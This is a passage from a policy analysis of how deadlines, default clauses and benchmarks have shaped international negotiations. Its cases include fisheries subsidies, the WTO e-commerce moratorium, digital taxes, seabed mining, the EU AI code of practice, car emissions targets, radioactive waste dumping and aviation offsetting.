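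The missed deadline was still of some use. So many leaders had come to Copenhagen that they could not easily go home with nothing, and they improvised the Copenhagen Accord. Much of it, including the temperature goal and the national pledges, was later carried into the Paris Agreement. Without a deadline in 2009, negotiators might have taken longer to discover that a treaty with negotiated emissions limits was out of reach.

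### A test ban with a date and a fissile material ban without one

In 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, agreed to extend it indefinitely. In a separate decision, they listed further steps toward disarmament. They wanted the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests "no later than 1996". They set no date for a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, and asked only for the "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks.

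Governments adopted the test ban on time, but the fissile material talks hardly began. The Conference set up a committee in August 1998 that met for a few weeks, and later attempts to restart the work have failed. In 2009, members agreed on a program that included negotiations, but Pakistan then stopped them from carrying it out. It argues that a ban on future production would leave India with a permanently larger stock.

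The same governments made both requests to the same body on the same day, but the two negotiations were at different stages, which weakens the comparison as evidence that setting a date helps. Test ban talks had been under way since January 1994, and the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing. On fissile material, the Conference had only just agreed on a mandate. Governments may have set a date for the test ban because they could already see how to finish it.

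The deadline seems to have affected the last few months of negotiations. In August 1996, India blocked the test ban text in Geneva, partly because it did not commit the nuclear-armed states to disarm by a fixed time. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The Assembly had asked for a treaty ready to sign that autumn, so supporters had a reason to find a way around India instead of waiting for the next session in Geneva. France and China had each conducted a final series of tests in time for the treaty, and China's last test took place six weeks before the vote.

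Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology, and those that have not ratified it include the United States, China and India. Although India could not prevent the treaty's adoption, it can still prevent its entry into force. The treaty may have discouraged testing anyway, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the 25 years after 1996.

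### Why some deadlines fail

Diplomats commonly blame missed deadlines on consensus rules, an undecided legal form, opposition from important states, or the ease of extending the talks. Each was present in at least some of these failures, but most were also present in successful cases. The table leaves out the last factor because governments could have extended the talks in every case.

| Talks and due date | Decision rule | Binding form settled in the mandate? | Important opponents | Result |
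|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests, 2005 | Consensus in practice | No | Brazil, United States | No mandate |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Consensus | No | United States and China, on each other's terms | Political accord |
| Plastics, 2024 | Consensus in practice | Yes | Saudi Arabia and other oil producers | No text so far |
| Fissile material, no date | Consensus | Yes | Pakistan | No real talks |
| Pandemics, 2024 | Two-thirds vote possible | No, but settled in 2022 | None able to block it | Adopted a year late; annex missing |
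| Kyoto, 1997 | Consensus | Yes | US Senate | Adopted on time; United States stayed out |
| Paris, 2015 | Consensus | Partly | None by 2015 | Adopted on time |
| Test ban, 1996 | Consensus, then a vote | Yes | India | Adopted on time; not in force |
| Mercury, 2013 | Consensus | Yes | None after 2009 | Agreed on time |

Governments reached agreement under a consensus rule at Kyoto, at Paris and in the mercury talks, but the rule becomes a serious obstacle when a state prefers no treaty and the others have no other forum that could adopt the text. Supporters of the test ban could go to the General Assembly. The prospect of an Assembly vote also weakened the opponents of a high seas treaty in 2015. Supporters of a fissile material ban could also go to the Assembly, but they would gain little from a treaty without Pakistan and India. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a consensus rule has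 given opponents a veto for thirteen years.

The evidence on legal form is weaker. The vague wording agreed at Bali let governments prepare for Copenhagen with incompatible aims, but the Durban wording was only a little clearer, and the talks that followed produced a treaty. The plastics mandate required a binding instrument from the beginning, but this has not helped. Disputes about what a treaty should cover, such as plastic production, seem to do more damage than disputes about its legal form, perhaps because governments can adjust the form at the end to win over a reluctant state, as they did in Paris.

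Opposition from important states best explains the cases. This explanation could be circular, because after a failure it is easy to decide that whoever objected was important. But Brazil and the United States had opposed a forest treaty well before the 2005 session, and oil producers had resisted production limits long before Busan. The clearest test is the mercury talks, which opened only after the United States reversed its position.

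A negotiating body can sometimes adopt a treaty over such opposition, as with the test ban, or go ahead without a state that will probably stay out, as with Kyoto and the Pandemic Agreement. The deadline then produces a text, but the opposition reappears when governments have to ratify it.

What an extension achieves seems to depend on whether the governments that matter already want a treaty. With another year, the pandemic negotiators agreed on most of a deal. The plastics negotiators have had two more years and have moved mainly toward the position of the states that want the least. The ease of extending talks cannot explain why some failed and others did not, because negotiators at Kyoto and Paris could have extended theirs as easily as those at Busan. Public embarrassment does not explain it either, since more than a hundred leaders attended Copenhagen, which failed, and about 150 attended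 Paris, which succeeded.

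## Clauses that fix what happens if no agreement is reached

In most of the negotiations described so far, governments that missed a deadline carried on much as before. Bargaining theory suggests that a deadline puts more pressure on negotiators when something changes on that day and governments cannot easily stop it. Five existing clauses specify such a change, for fishing subsidies, tariffs on electronic trade, taxes on technology companies, seabed mining and the European Union's rules for AI models. Some apply to arrangements that were already binding, but all show how negotiators behave when they know in advance what will happen if they do not reach agreement.

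### Fisheries subsidies: a treaty that may lapse in 2029

Governments spend an estimated $35 billion a year on subsidies for their fishing industries. Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) cites research that classes more than $22 billion of this as harmful. WTO members began negotiating limits in 2001, missed a UN deadline of 2020, and in June 2022 adopted the part they could agree on. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. It does not include general limits on subsidies that enlarge fleets, such as subsidies for fuel and new vessels.

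Article 12, printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023), sets a deadline for completing that unfinished part. If members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of the agreement's entry into force on 15 September 2025, the agreement "shall stand immediately terminated", unless the WTO's General Council decides otherwise. USTR, the US government's trade office, said the clause was meant to maintain momentum toward a more ambitious agreement.

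If the talks failed, governments that want stricter rules would lose the most. A government that subsidizes its fleet's fuel could continue, because the 2022 agreement leaves most fuel subsidies alone, and that government would also be free of the agreement's existing limits. Members that never ratified would lose nothing. In November 2026, 42 members, a quarter of the total, had not ratified, and they accounted for almost 20 percent of the world's sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). They include Indonesia, the second-largest fishing nation.

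Indonesia is also one of three members blocking the fuller rules, along with India and the United States. India and Indonesia object that the draft would let countries keep subsidies if they can prove that their fish stocks are healthy, which is easier for rich countries with good data. The US government has not said publicly what it dislikes in the text. India ratified the 2022 agreement this year, but Governance Now's *Distinguishing Fish 1 and Fish 2* (2026) argues that India kept its full leverage over the second agreement. Ratifying also changed little for India initially, since developing countries are exempt from legal challenges over most subsidies in their own waters until September 2027.

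The General Council could save the agreement, but it works by consensus, so any member could let the agreement lapse or demand something in return for saving it. WTO rules permit a majority vote when consensus fails, though members almost never hold one. In July 2025, before the four years had started, one member proposed that the agreement's survival no longer depend on the unfinished talks. According to *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), a policy brief from the South Centre, a research body of developing countries, many members thought the idea could wait until the ministerial conference now expected in 2028. If governments expect a rescue, the deadline will put little pressure on them.

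Members could also meet the Article 12 deadline with a text that changes few subsidies. The South Centre points out that they need only adopt the new rules, not ratify them, and that earlier mandates were for "comprehensive and effective" rules, while Article 12 requires only comprehensive ones. An Indian trade specialist told Mongabay that most members, though not India, would rather accept a weak result than prolong the talks.

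So far the clause has not sped up the talks. Two weeks after the agreement took effect, the US government refused to negotiate further on the current draft, and talks resumed only in autumn 2026, after a break of about a year. These meetings are exploratory, and full negotiations should restart in 2027, when at least fifteen months of the four years will have passed. The clause could still work despite the slow start, since bargaining models predict that governments will settle late if they settle at all, and the 2028 conference will be a better test of it.

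### Electronic commerce: a moratorium that expired

In 1998, WTO members declared that they would go on "not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". This moratorium covered products such as downloaded films and software, although members never agreed whether it protected the content or only the transmission. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, classifies it as soft law because no member could bring a WTO case over a breach.

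Members had to renew the moratorium at each ministerial conference, roughly every two years. They failed to do so in 1999 and 2003, when conferences in Seattle and Cancún collapsed over other issues, but later restored it both times. The two gaps totaled two years and nine months, and no member introduced duties during them, according to South Centre's *Unpacking the WTO MC13 Decision on the Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024).

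Renewal became harder as digital trade grew. India, Indonesia, South Africa and other developing countries came to see the moratorium as a loss of tariff revenue, and threatened to block its renewal in 2022. Members then agreed on an expiry date but allowed for an extension. Digital Watch's *Renewal or beginning of the end of WTO’s e-commerce moratorium?* compares that wording with the 2024 decision, which no longer mentions an extension. The 2024 decision kept the moratorium until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, and added that it "will expire on that date" (WTO, 2024).

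At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, most governments still wanted to avoid that outcome. The United States had asked for a permanent moratorium, while India and South Africa had insisted on letting it expire, but all three compromised. The remaining dispute was over how long to extend it. Brazil and Türkiye would accept two more years, and the United States wanted almost five, until the end of 2030. Members did not reach agreement, and the moratorium expired. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 164 members accepted the longer extension and that Brazil and Türkiye blocked it.

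The result resembles Fearon's war of attrition, since both sides apparently preferred either extension to none. They could hold out because failure had few immediate consequences for them. Tariffs on downloads are difficult to collect, the two earlier gaps had done no visible harm, and the US government already had promises from dozens of countries not to impose such tariffs. Members had also tied the decision to other disputes. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* notes that some developing countries would accept a longer moratorium only with an equally long freeze on certain complaints about intellectual property, and that formal approval of a WTO reform plan also depended on a deal.

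The deadline was not final, since the General Council could still revive the moratorium. Türkiye announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the Council's October meeting ended without a decision (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Meanwhile, Brazil promulgated a digital agreement in August with its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc (Macia, 2026, *Lula promulga acordo digital com o Mercosul após barrar proposta dos EUA*).

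Smaller groups of WTO members have gone ahead with their own commitments. In May, 23 members promised not to impose duties on one another's electronic transmissions. A larger group of 67 plans to bring into force a separate agreement on electronic commerce, which would permanently ban such duties among its members. If it succeeds, a binding rule will replace the voluntary one for about 40 percent of the WTO's membership. Other members have blocked attempts to make the agreement part of WTO law. The US government disputes the director-general's authority to hold the agreement's official documents, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

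The group announced its plan for this larger agreement on 28 March, before the moratorium lapsed, so the expiry did not cause it. But Jose writes that doubts about renewal had already made the agreement's article on duties more important to the negotiators. The approaching date may therefore have encouraged governments that wanted a permanent rule to seek one among themselves, without persuading the others to join.

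### Digital taxes: a freeze that outlasted its treaty

Large technology companies can earn a great deal in a country without paying much profit tax there. Several governments responded with digital services taxes, which apply to a company's local revenue. Most of the companies affected are American, and the US government considers the taxes discriminatory.

In October 2021, members of a group of about 140 countries, organized by the OECD and the G20, agreed as a compromise to negotiate a treaty giving the countries where customers live a share of the right to tax the largest multinationals. No member would impose a new digital services tax before "the earlier of 31 December 2023 or the coming into force" of the treaty. Governments that already had such taxes would repeal them once the treaty took effect. The draft treaty would prohibit digital services taxes, according to the law firm Linklaters'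 note *OECD publishes treaty to shake up taxing rights over tech multinationals*.

The treaty was not ready in time. In July 2023, 138 countries extended the freeze to the end of 2024, according to International Tax Review's *OECD extends pillar one timeline in outcome statement*. Canada refused to join them. The extension was conditional on at least thirty countries, home to at least 60 percent of the affected companies, signing the treaty by the end of 2023. This condition was not met, so the freeze formally ended that December, though many governments continued to observe it. Negotiators then missed a new target of June 2024, according to International Tax Review's *Amount A deadline passes without agreement*.

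While the freeze lasted, it protected American companies from new taxes even without a treaty. The US government also had a strong position in the talks because the draft could not enter into force without US ratification, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A country that had postponed its own tax gave up revenue every year and received nothing in return unless the treaty took effect.

The end of the freeze formally reversed these positions, since any government could introduce a tax, but the US government could retaliate. Canada's digital services tax became law in June 2024. A year later, President Trump broke off trade talks because of it, and the Canadian government abandoned the tax within two days. In practice, the default outcome for Canada was a trade dispute with its largest export market, a possibility the 2021 agreement had not mentioned.

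The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) observed in March that countries now feel free to keep their digital taxes or introduce new ones. That same month, a US Treasury official said that Washington was willing to act against such taxes and that the old treaty plan was no longer the framework for talks, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). In January, a senior EU official had predicted that new talks would depart from the old plan, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan* (2026).

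The group has therefore chosen to begin a "constructive dialogue" on digital taxation instead of trying to revive the treaty, according to Miller & Chevalier's *No Summer Vacation (Yet) From Multilateral Tax Initiatives*. The OECD expects to publish a report on the subject by the end of 2026, according to International Tax Review's *Pillar One*.

### Seabed mining: a two-year rule with an unclear ending

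The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It has rules for exploration but none yet for commercial mining. Under a 1994 agreement that implements part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state can give notice that one of its companies intends to apply for a mining license. The Authority's Council then has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the convention's general principles.

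Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 11,500 people, invoked this rule in June 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two years ended on 9 July 2023 without regulations. The Council then aimed to finish in 2025, but that July delegates still had a "heavily bracketed" text, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). NationofChange's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority later gave assurances that it would finish by the end of 2026, but that observers considered the rules far from complete in July 2026.

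The default seems to favor mining companies. Normally, if the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. Opponents of mining therefore had a reason to agree on strict regulations before anyone applied.

But governments disagreed about what the default required. Some thought the Council had to approve an application, while others thought it could consider one and turn it down. It was also unclear what environmental standards would apply. In 2023, the Council stated that commercial mining should not take place without regulations, but it did not settle whether it could refuse an application. Opponents could therefore let the deadline pass in the hope of stopping the first license later. The two-year rule also drew attention to how soon mining might start, and more than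 thirty governments have since called for a pause or a ban.

The Metals Company never used the default either. It had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025 but decided to seek permits only from the US government, according to Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement*. The United States has not joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea and issues permits under its own 1980 law. The company may have judged that a provisional license of doubtful legality would not satisfy its investors, though the US government's support for seabed mining also made the American route more attractive.

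The application to the US government was still pending in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The Authority has been investigating since July 2025 whether the company is violating its exploration contracts. Two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June. Even so, the Council agreed on 20 July to extend the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council of the ISA relating to an application*, 2026). More than three years after the deadline, the company can still explore under the Authority's rules but has no license to mine.

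### The EU's AI code: common rules in reserve

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so it provided for a voluntary code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, that would give companies a recognized way to show that they comply.

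Article 56(9) allowed the European Commission to set "common rules" through implementing acts if the code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate. Companies would then have lost the chance to negotiate the details in the code, although the Commission would have needed support from the member states to adopt the rules.

Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants. They missed the May date but published the final text on 10 July 2025, and the Commission declared it adequate on 1 August, one day before the deadline. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Because the code was adequate, the Commission did not need to use its power to write common rules.

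The reserve power gave companies a reason to cooperate, since they would have had less influence over the alternative text. But they wanted practical guidance anyway, because their legal duties began on the same day as the deadline. The Commission, which judged whether the code was adequate, also had an incentive to accept one with some weaknesses, because its own staff would have had to write the replacement if it rejected the code.

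### What the defaults did to the bargaining

| Clause | If there is no agreement by the date | Who gains from the default | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries, Article 12 | The 2022 agreement ends, unless the General Council saves it | Members that want few limits on subsidies | Talks continue; the agreement may end in September 2029 |
| E-commerce moratorium | The promise not to impose duties lapses | Governments that may want to tax downloads | Lapsed in March 2026; smaller groups have made their own promises |
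| Digital tax freeze | New taxes become possible | Governments that want to tax, unless the US retaliates | No treaty; a new dialogue |
| Seabed two-year rule | The Council must consider an application without finished rules | Mining companies, in theory | No regulations and no license under the rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 56(9) | The Commission may write common rules | Supporters of stricter rules, probably | Code adopted; power unused |

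None of the four clauses agreed between governments has yet led to the agreement it was meant to encourage. Four cases, one of them unfinished, are too few to show that defaults never work, but they suggest why a strong default is hard to write.

A default should put the most pressure on negotiators when it destroys something both sides value. The fisheries clause comes closest to this, but the members that most value the existing agreement are also the ones asking for more. To put pressure on the reluctant members, its drafters would have had to threaten something those members also wanted to keep. Like state B in the earlier numerical example, the reluctant members would probably have asked for something in return for accepting such a clause.

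A side that benefits from the default can delay agreement. The digital tax freeze let the United States delay at other countries' expense, and its expiry did not fully shift the advantage to them, because the US government had other ways to put pressure on them. Negotiators who choose a default years in advance must guess who will be able to accept it when the deadline arrives. In the tax talks, for example, the US government that took office in January 2025 rejected the compromise its predecessor had supported.

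Vague wording weakens a deadline differently depending on which part of the clause is vague. The seabed rule was unclear about what would happen without agreement by the deadline, so neither the mining company nor its opponents could rely on it. The fisheries and AI clauses are clearer about the outcome, but the test for avoiding it is open to interpretation. Negotiators can pass with a weak text if the body that judges whether it is "comprehensive" or "adequate" would prefer not to apply the default.

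The decision rule matters as much as the wording. The e-commerce moratorium ended because keeping it required consensus, so two members could block the longer extension. If the moratorium had continued until all members agreed to end it, those two could not have ended it, but governments that disliked it would have been less willing to accept it in 1998. In the EU, the Commission could have imposed rules without the companies' consent, but international bodies seldom have such power over states.

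Only some of these cases involve a move from voluntary to binding rules. The fisheries and seabed clauses belong to treaties and concern adding more binding rules, so they only show how defaults work. The EU clause could have replaced a voluntary code with binding rules, but it applied to companies that already had legal duties, within a union that can legislate for them. The e-commerce moratorium was a voluntary arrangement between states, but its expiry clause did not provide for a treaty, and the 67 members wrote their treaty separately. Of the five, only the digital tax freeze is a true conversion clause between states, because governments tied a voluntary promise to a planned treaty. After both dates passed, they went back to a dialogue.

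## Performance targets, scientific reviews and accidents as triggers

The defaults in the previous section depended mainly on a date. A body can instead make the move to binding rules depend on a benchmark, such as how well a voluntary promise has worked or what a scientific panel finds. Accidents can also trigger the move, usually without any clause that provides for it. The body that judges whether a benchmark has been met often lacks the power to act on the result.

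### Carmakers: 140 grams by 2008

In the mid-1990s, European Union governments wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, down from 186 grams in 1995. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, first sought a voluntary agreement with the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose ten members included Volkswagen, Renault and Fiat. In July 1998, ACEA promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations later made the same promise for 2009.

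In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission announced that it would propose a law if ACEA missed its promised target or made too little progress toward it, unless the Commission was satisfied that the carmakers were not to blame. It would judge progress mainly against an interim range of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. The European Commission's *CO2 emissions from cars*, a brochure published with ACEA, lists some of the conditions the carmakers had assumed, including better fuel, helpful tax policies and similar efforts by foreign competitors.

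Both sides could agree on the numbers because governments already had a standard laboratory test for car emissions. National registration authorities, not the companies, were to supply the sales data. When the test procedure changed, officials reduced the later results by 0.7 percent to keep them comparable. The table gives these adjusted averages from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), next to the averages European makers would have reached with equal annual cuts from 1995.

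| Year | Equal yearly cuts to 140 g by 2008 | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 168.3 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2003 | 157.7 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2006 | 147.1 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2008 | 140.0 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

The interim range was too easy because it was 7 to 12 grams above the level that equal annual cuts would have required. European makers had reached the range by 2000 and were below it by 2002, but they were still falling behind the pace of equal cuts. After 2003 they needed to cut 4.5 grams a year, and over the next three years they averaged less than one.

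The target was also collective. A company that spent heavily on cleaner engines improved an average it shared with its rivals, and no company faced an individual penalty if the group missed the target. Meanwhile, cars were getting bigger and more powerful, which offset part of the gain from better technology.

In February 2007, almost two years before the deadline, the European Commission gave up on the voluntary approach. Its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007) relied mainly on figures for 2004, when the average for all makers was 163 grams. The Commission concluded that the agreement "did not succeed" and that it needed to propose a law. The final figures supported this judgment, since European makers achieved a little under three quarters of the promised cut.

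But the Commission acted on the trend and on the EU's wish to reach 120 grams by 2012 rather than on a missed benchmark, since the carmakers had passed the only test that had fallen due. Agence Europe's *Commission to present revised CO2 emission reduction strategy for cars on Wednesday* describes intense political controversy over the decision, fuelled by German carmakers and their government. That October, Chris Davies (2007), the member of the European Parliament responsible for the subject, complained that the failure had been evident for some five years. In 2002, European makers were about 3 grams behind the path of equal cuts, but judged by the interim range they appeared to be doing well.

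The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) introduced binding rules in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and left a further 10-gram cut to measures such as better tires and biofuels. Each manufacturer received its own target, looser for makers of heavier cars, and had to pay a charge for exceeding it. This removed the weakness of the shared average. However, the 120-gram goal that governments had once set for 2005 was now out of reach even for 2012.

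European carmakers' average emissions fell by 2.7 grams in 2007, 4.7 in 2008 and 7.2 in 2009. The European Commission thought some manufacturers might have been preparing for the new law, but it also credited the financial crisis and government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. The law may therefore have influenced manufacturers more than the threat of one had, though the timing makes this hard to prove.

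The carmakers also had an incentive to do well in the laboratory. They could choose a test car's tires, adjust its settings and exploit tolerances in the procedure, none of which lowered emissions in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Most of this gap's growth came after 2009, when companies faced penalties, so part of the improvement measured after that date did not occur on the road. Tests of AI capability carry the same risk. The EU began replacing the laboratory test with a more realistic one in 2017.

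The case is a weak guide for most international bodies, because the EU could legislate. The German government could fight the Commission's proposal and win concessions, but it could not veto a law that the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments supported, and the carmakers had no vote. In a body that works by consensus, the members that missed a target would have to agree to the consequences. Even with its unusual powers, the EU took almost eleven years to get from the promise to a law, and another six to apply it in full.

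### Radioactive waste: two reviews and a ban

Thirteen countries dumped radioactive waste at sea between 1946 and 1993. The London Convention of 1972, a treaty on dumping, banned this for the most radioactive waste but let governments issue permits for the rest. *Sea disposal of radioactive wastes* (Sjoblom and Linsley, 1994) records that dumping in the northeast Atlantic peaked in the early 1980s. Britain accounted for more than three quarters of the radioactivity dumped in the Atlantic.

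At a meeting of the convention's parties in February 1983, the Pacific island states of Kiribati and Nauru proposed a complete ban. Amendments to the convention's lists of prohibited substances had to have a scientific or technical basis. The British government saw no such basis and instructed its delegation to oppose the proposal, according to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament. The meeting voted instead for a voluntary suspension while experts reviewed the safety of dumping. That April, a British minister told Parliament that "no such moratorium is in force", because the vote had not changed the convention (Hansard, 1983).

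The British government still planned to dump waste that summer, but the seamen's union and other transport unions refused to handle it. Britain, which had dumped the most in the Atlantic, therefore followed a voluntary rule it had rejected. The Soviet Union, which accounts for about two thirds of the radioactivity that countries dumped worldwide, had not told the other parties about its dumping and continued it.

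The experts reported in 1985 that they had found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea dumping differently from other ways of disposing of the waste. Supporters of a ban had therefore lost on the question as the British had put it. But the parties agreed that the report had not shown dumping to be harmless either. In *Resolution LDC.21(9) Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, published by the International Maritime Organization, they asked instead for studies of whether it "can be proven" that dumping would do no harm. This change meant that uncertain evidence now favored opponents of dumping rather than its supporters.

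The parties also extended the suspension indefinitely, until these studies were complete, and added political, legal, economic and social questions to the scientific ones. A government that wanted to resume dumping therefore had to wait for a report that its opponents had little reason to speed up.

The new panel finished in the summer of 1993, after seven years. Sjoblom and Linsley describe its scientific conclusions as ambiguous, partly because many participants had fixed positions. Governments on both sides then quoted the report. Sjoblom and Linsley add that none of the technical evidence pointed to significant harm from properly conducted dumping of solid low-level waste. Both authors had a stake in the matter, because they worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had written the guidance on such dumping. But the 1985 panel had reached much the same view.

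The ban came after Russia dumped liquid radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan in October 1993; the scientific test did not trigger it. Within weeks of the dumping, the American and Japanese governments came out in favor of a ban, and on 12 November the parties adopted one by 37 votes to none, with five abstentions. Britain, France and Belgium abstained, but they had already accepted a separate agreement not to resume dumping for 15 years. The Independent pointed out that rejecting the new ban would have made Britain unpopular for no immediate gain.

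The change was quick because the convention let its parties amend the lists by a two-thirds vote. The ban took effect a hundred days later for every party that did not formally opt out. IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993) continued the old suspension for any state that opted out. Only Russia did, and when it accepted the ban in 2005, all 81 parties had accepted it, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

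The review mattered mainly because, while it was under way, governments had ten years without legal dumping in which to arrange storage on land. This made a ban easier for them to accept in 1993 than it would have been in 1983. The ban itself also requires a new scientific review within 25 years and every 25 years after that. The default is now the opposite of the one in 1983, so dumping remains illegal if the scientists are uncertain or the parties cannot agree.

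### Airlines: a threshold set eleven years ahead

Governments can avoid arguments over whether a voluntary phase has succeeded by deciding in advance when it will end. In 2016, the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). If the sector's emissions rise above a baseline, airlines must buy carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Participation is voluntary for states from 2021 to 2026 and mandatory for most large aviation states from 2027 to 2035.

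The benchmark for including a state in CORSIA is its share of international air traffic in 2018, measured as the weight of passengers and cargo in tonnes multiplied by the distance flown. According to ICAO's *Implementing Aviation's Global Market-based Measure CORSIA* (2026), a state is included if it had at least 0.5 percent of this traffic, or if it is among the states with the most traffic that together account for 90 percent. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. The benchmark does not require anyone to judge whether the voluntary phase worked, and states cannot change their 2018 traffic.

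By July 2026, 126 states were taking part in CORSIA, according to AIN's *ICAO urges greater member state CORSIA co-operation* (2026), and the 2027 date still stood. The ICAO Assembly had reaffirmed the scheme in 2025 (ICAO, *CORSIA Newsletter*, 2026). In *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*, Aslam (2026) expects China, India and Brazil to join for the first time in 2027. Their entry would have a large effect because the scheme covers only routes between two participating states, so a flight from London to Beijing does not count until China joins.

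"Mandatory" has a limited meaning here. Under the 1944 convention that created ICAO, a state that does not follow an ICAO standard must notify the organization of the difference, but ICAO cannot fine it. China and Russia have entered reservations to the Assembly's decisions on CORSIA. ICAO will know more in 2028, when states report their airlines' emissions for 2027.

Governments have also moved the baseline. A precise number gives little protection if the members it binds can change it whenever it becomes expensive. The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic grounded most flights in 2020, and including that year would have made airlines pay for ordinary traffic as it recovered. ICAO's governing council therefore dropped 2020 from the calculation for the first three years. In 2022, the Assembly set the baseline for later years at 85 percent of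 2019 emissions. The first change had a good reason, but it also left airlines with nothing to offset until 2024.

ICAO has handled missing data better. For 2024, GreenAir News reports a baseline of about 305.5 million tonnes for the routes covered. That year's emissions total used reports from 126 states and estimates for 12 others, so a state could not stop the calculation by failing to report.

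The EU's power to legislate has also influenced CORSIA. In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for emissions on flights into and out of Europe. After protests from the United States, China and India, it suspended the charge on intercontinental flights to give ICAO time to agree on a global scheme. ICAO's July 2026 newsletter includes a statement on a proposal to expand the EU system. Many ICAO members would prefer CORSIA to European rules, so they have a reason to keep it going that is unrelated to its own timetable.

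### Ships without crews: a trial before the rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is trying a longer sequence for ships that operate with few or no people on board. In May 2026, its safety committee adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the committee is due to begin designing a trial phase at its December 2026 session and to start drafting a mandatory code in 2028. It expects to adopt that code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. SWZ Maritime's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) explains that the voluntary period will last at least two years before drafting begins.

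These dates have already slipped. The IMO earlier planned to have a mandatory code in force by January 2028. Members approved the revised timetable in 2025, according to the shipping news site gCaptain.

During the trial, governments are to submit data on how the voluntary code works. The U.S. Coast Guard says the purpose is to find where "the evidence demonstrates a need for amendments and additions". The trial is therefore meant to improve the text, and whether the code becomes mandatory does not depend on a set number of collisions or successful voyages. A threshold would be hard to choose anyway, because few such ships are in service and serious accidents will probably be rare. A few years without a serious accident might be due to good rules or just to light traffic.

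The mandatory code would become part of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which nearly all shipping nations have joined. Amendments to its technical chapters do not need a new round of ratifications. Once two thirds of the parties voting have adopted an amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of all parties, or from parties whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A government that does nothing is therefore bound, as it would not be under an ordinary treaty.

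This procedure also makes the 2030 deadline stronger than most negotiating deadlines. The IMO normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only every four years, and governments must adopt them at least eighteen months earlier. If the committee misses July 2030, the next regular date for entry into force is 2036, though the committee can make exceptions.

IMO members have converted voluntary codes this way before, at very different speeds. A code on the safe management of ships, adopted in 1993, became mandatory in 1998. The code on carrying dangerous goods dates from 1965 and became mandatory only in 2004. Members had the same convenient legal procedure available for most of that time, so having one helps only when governments want to use it.

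### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

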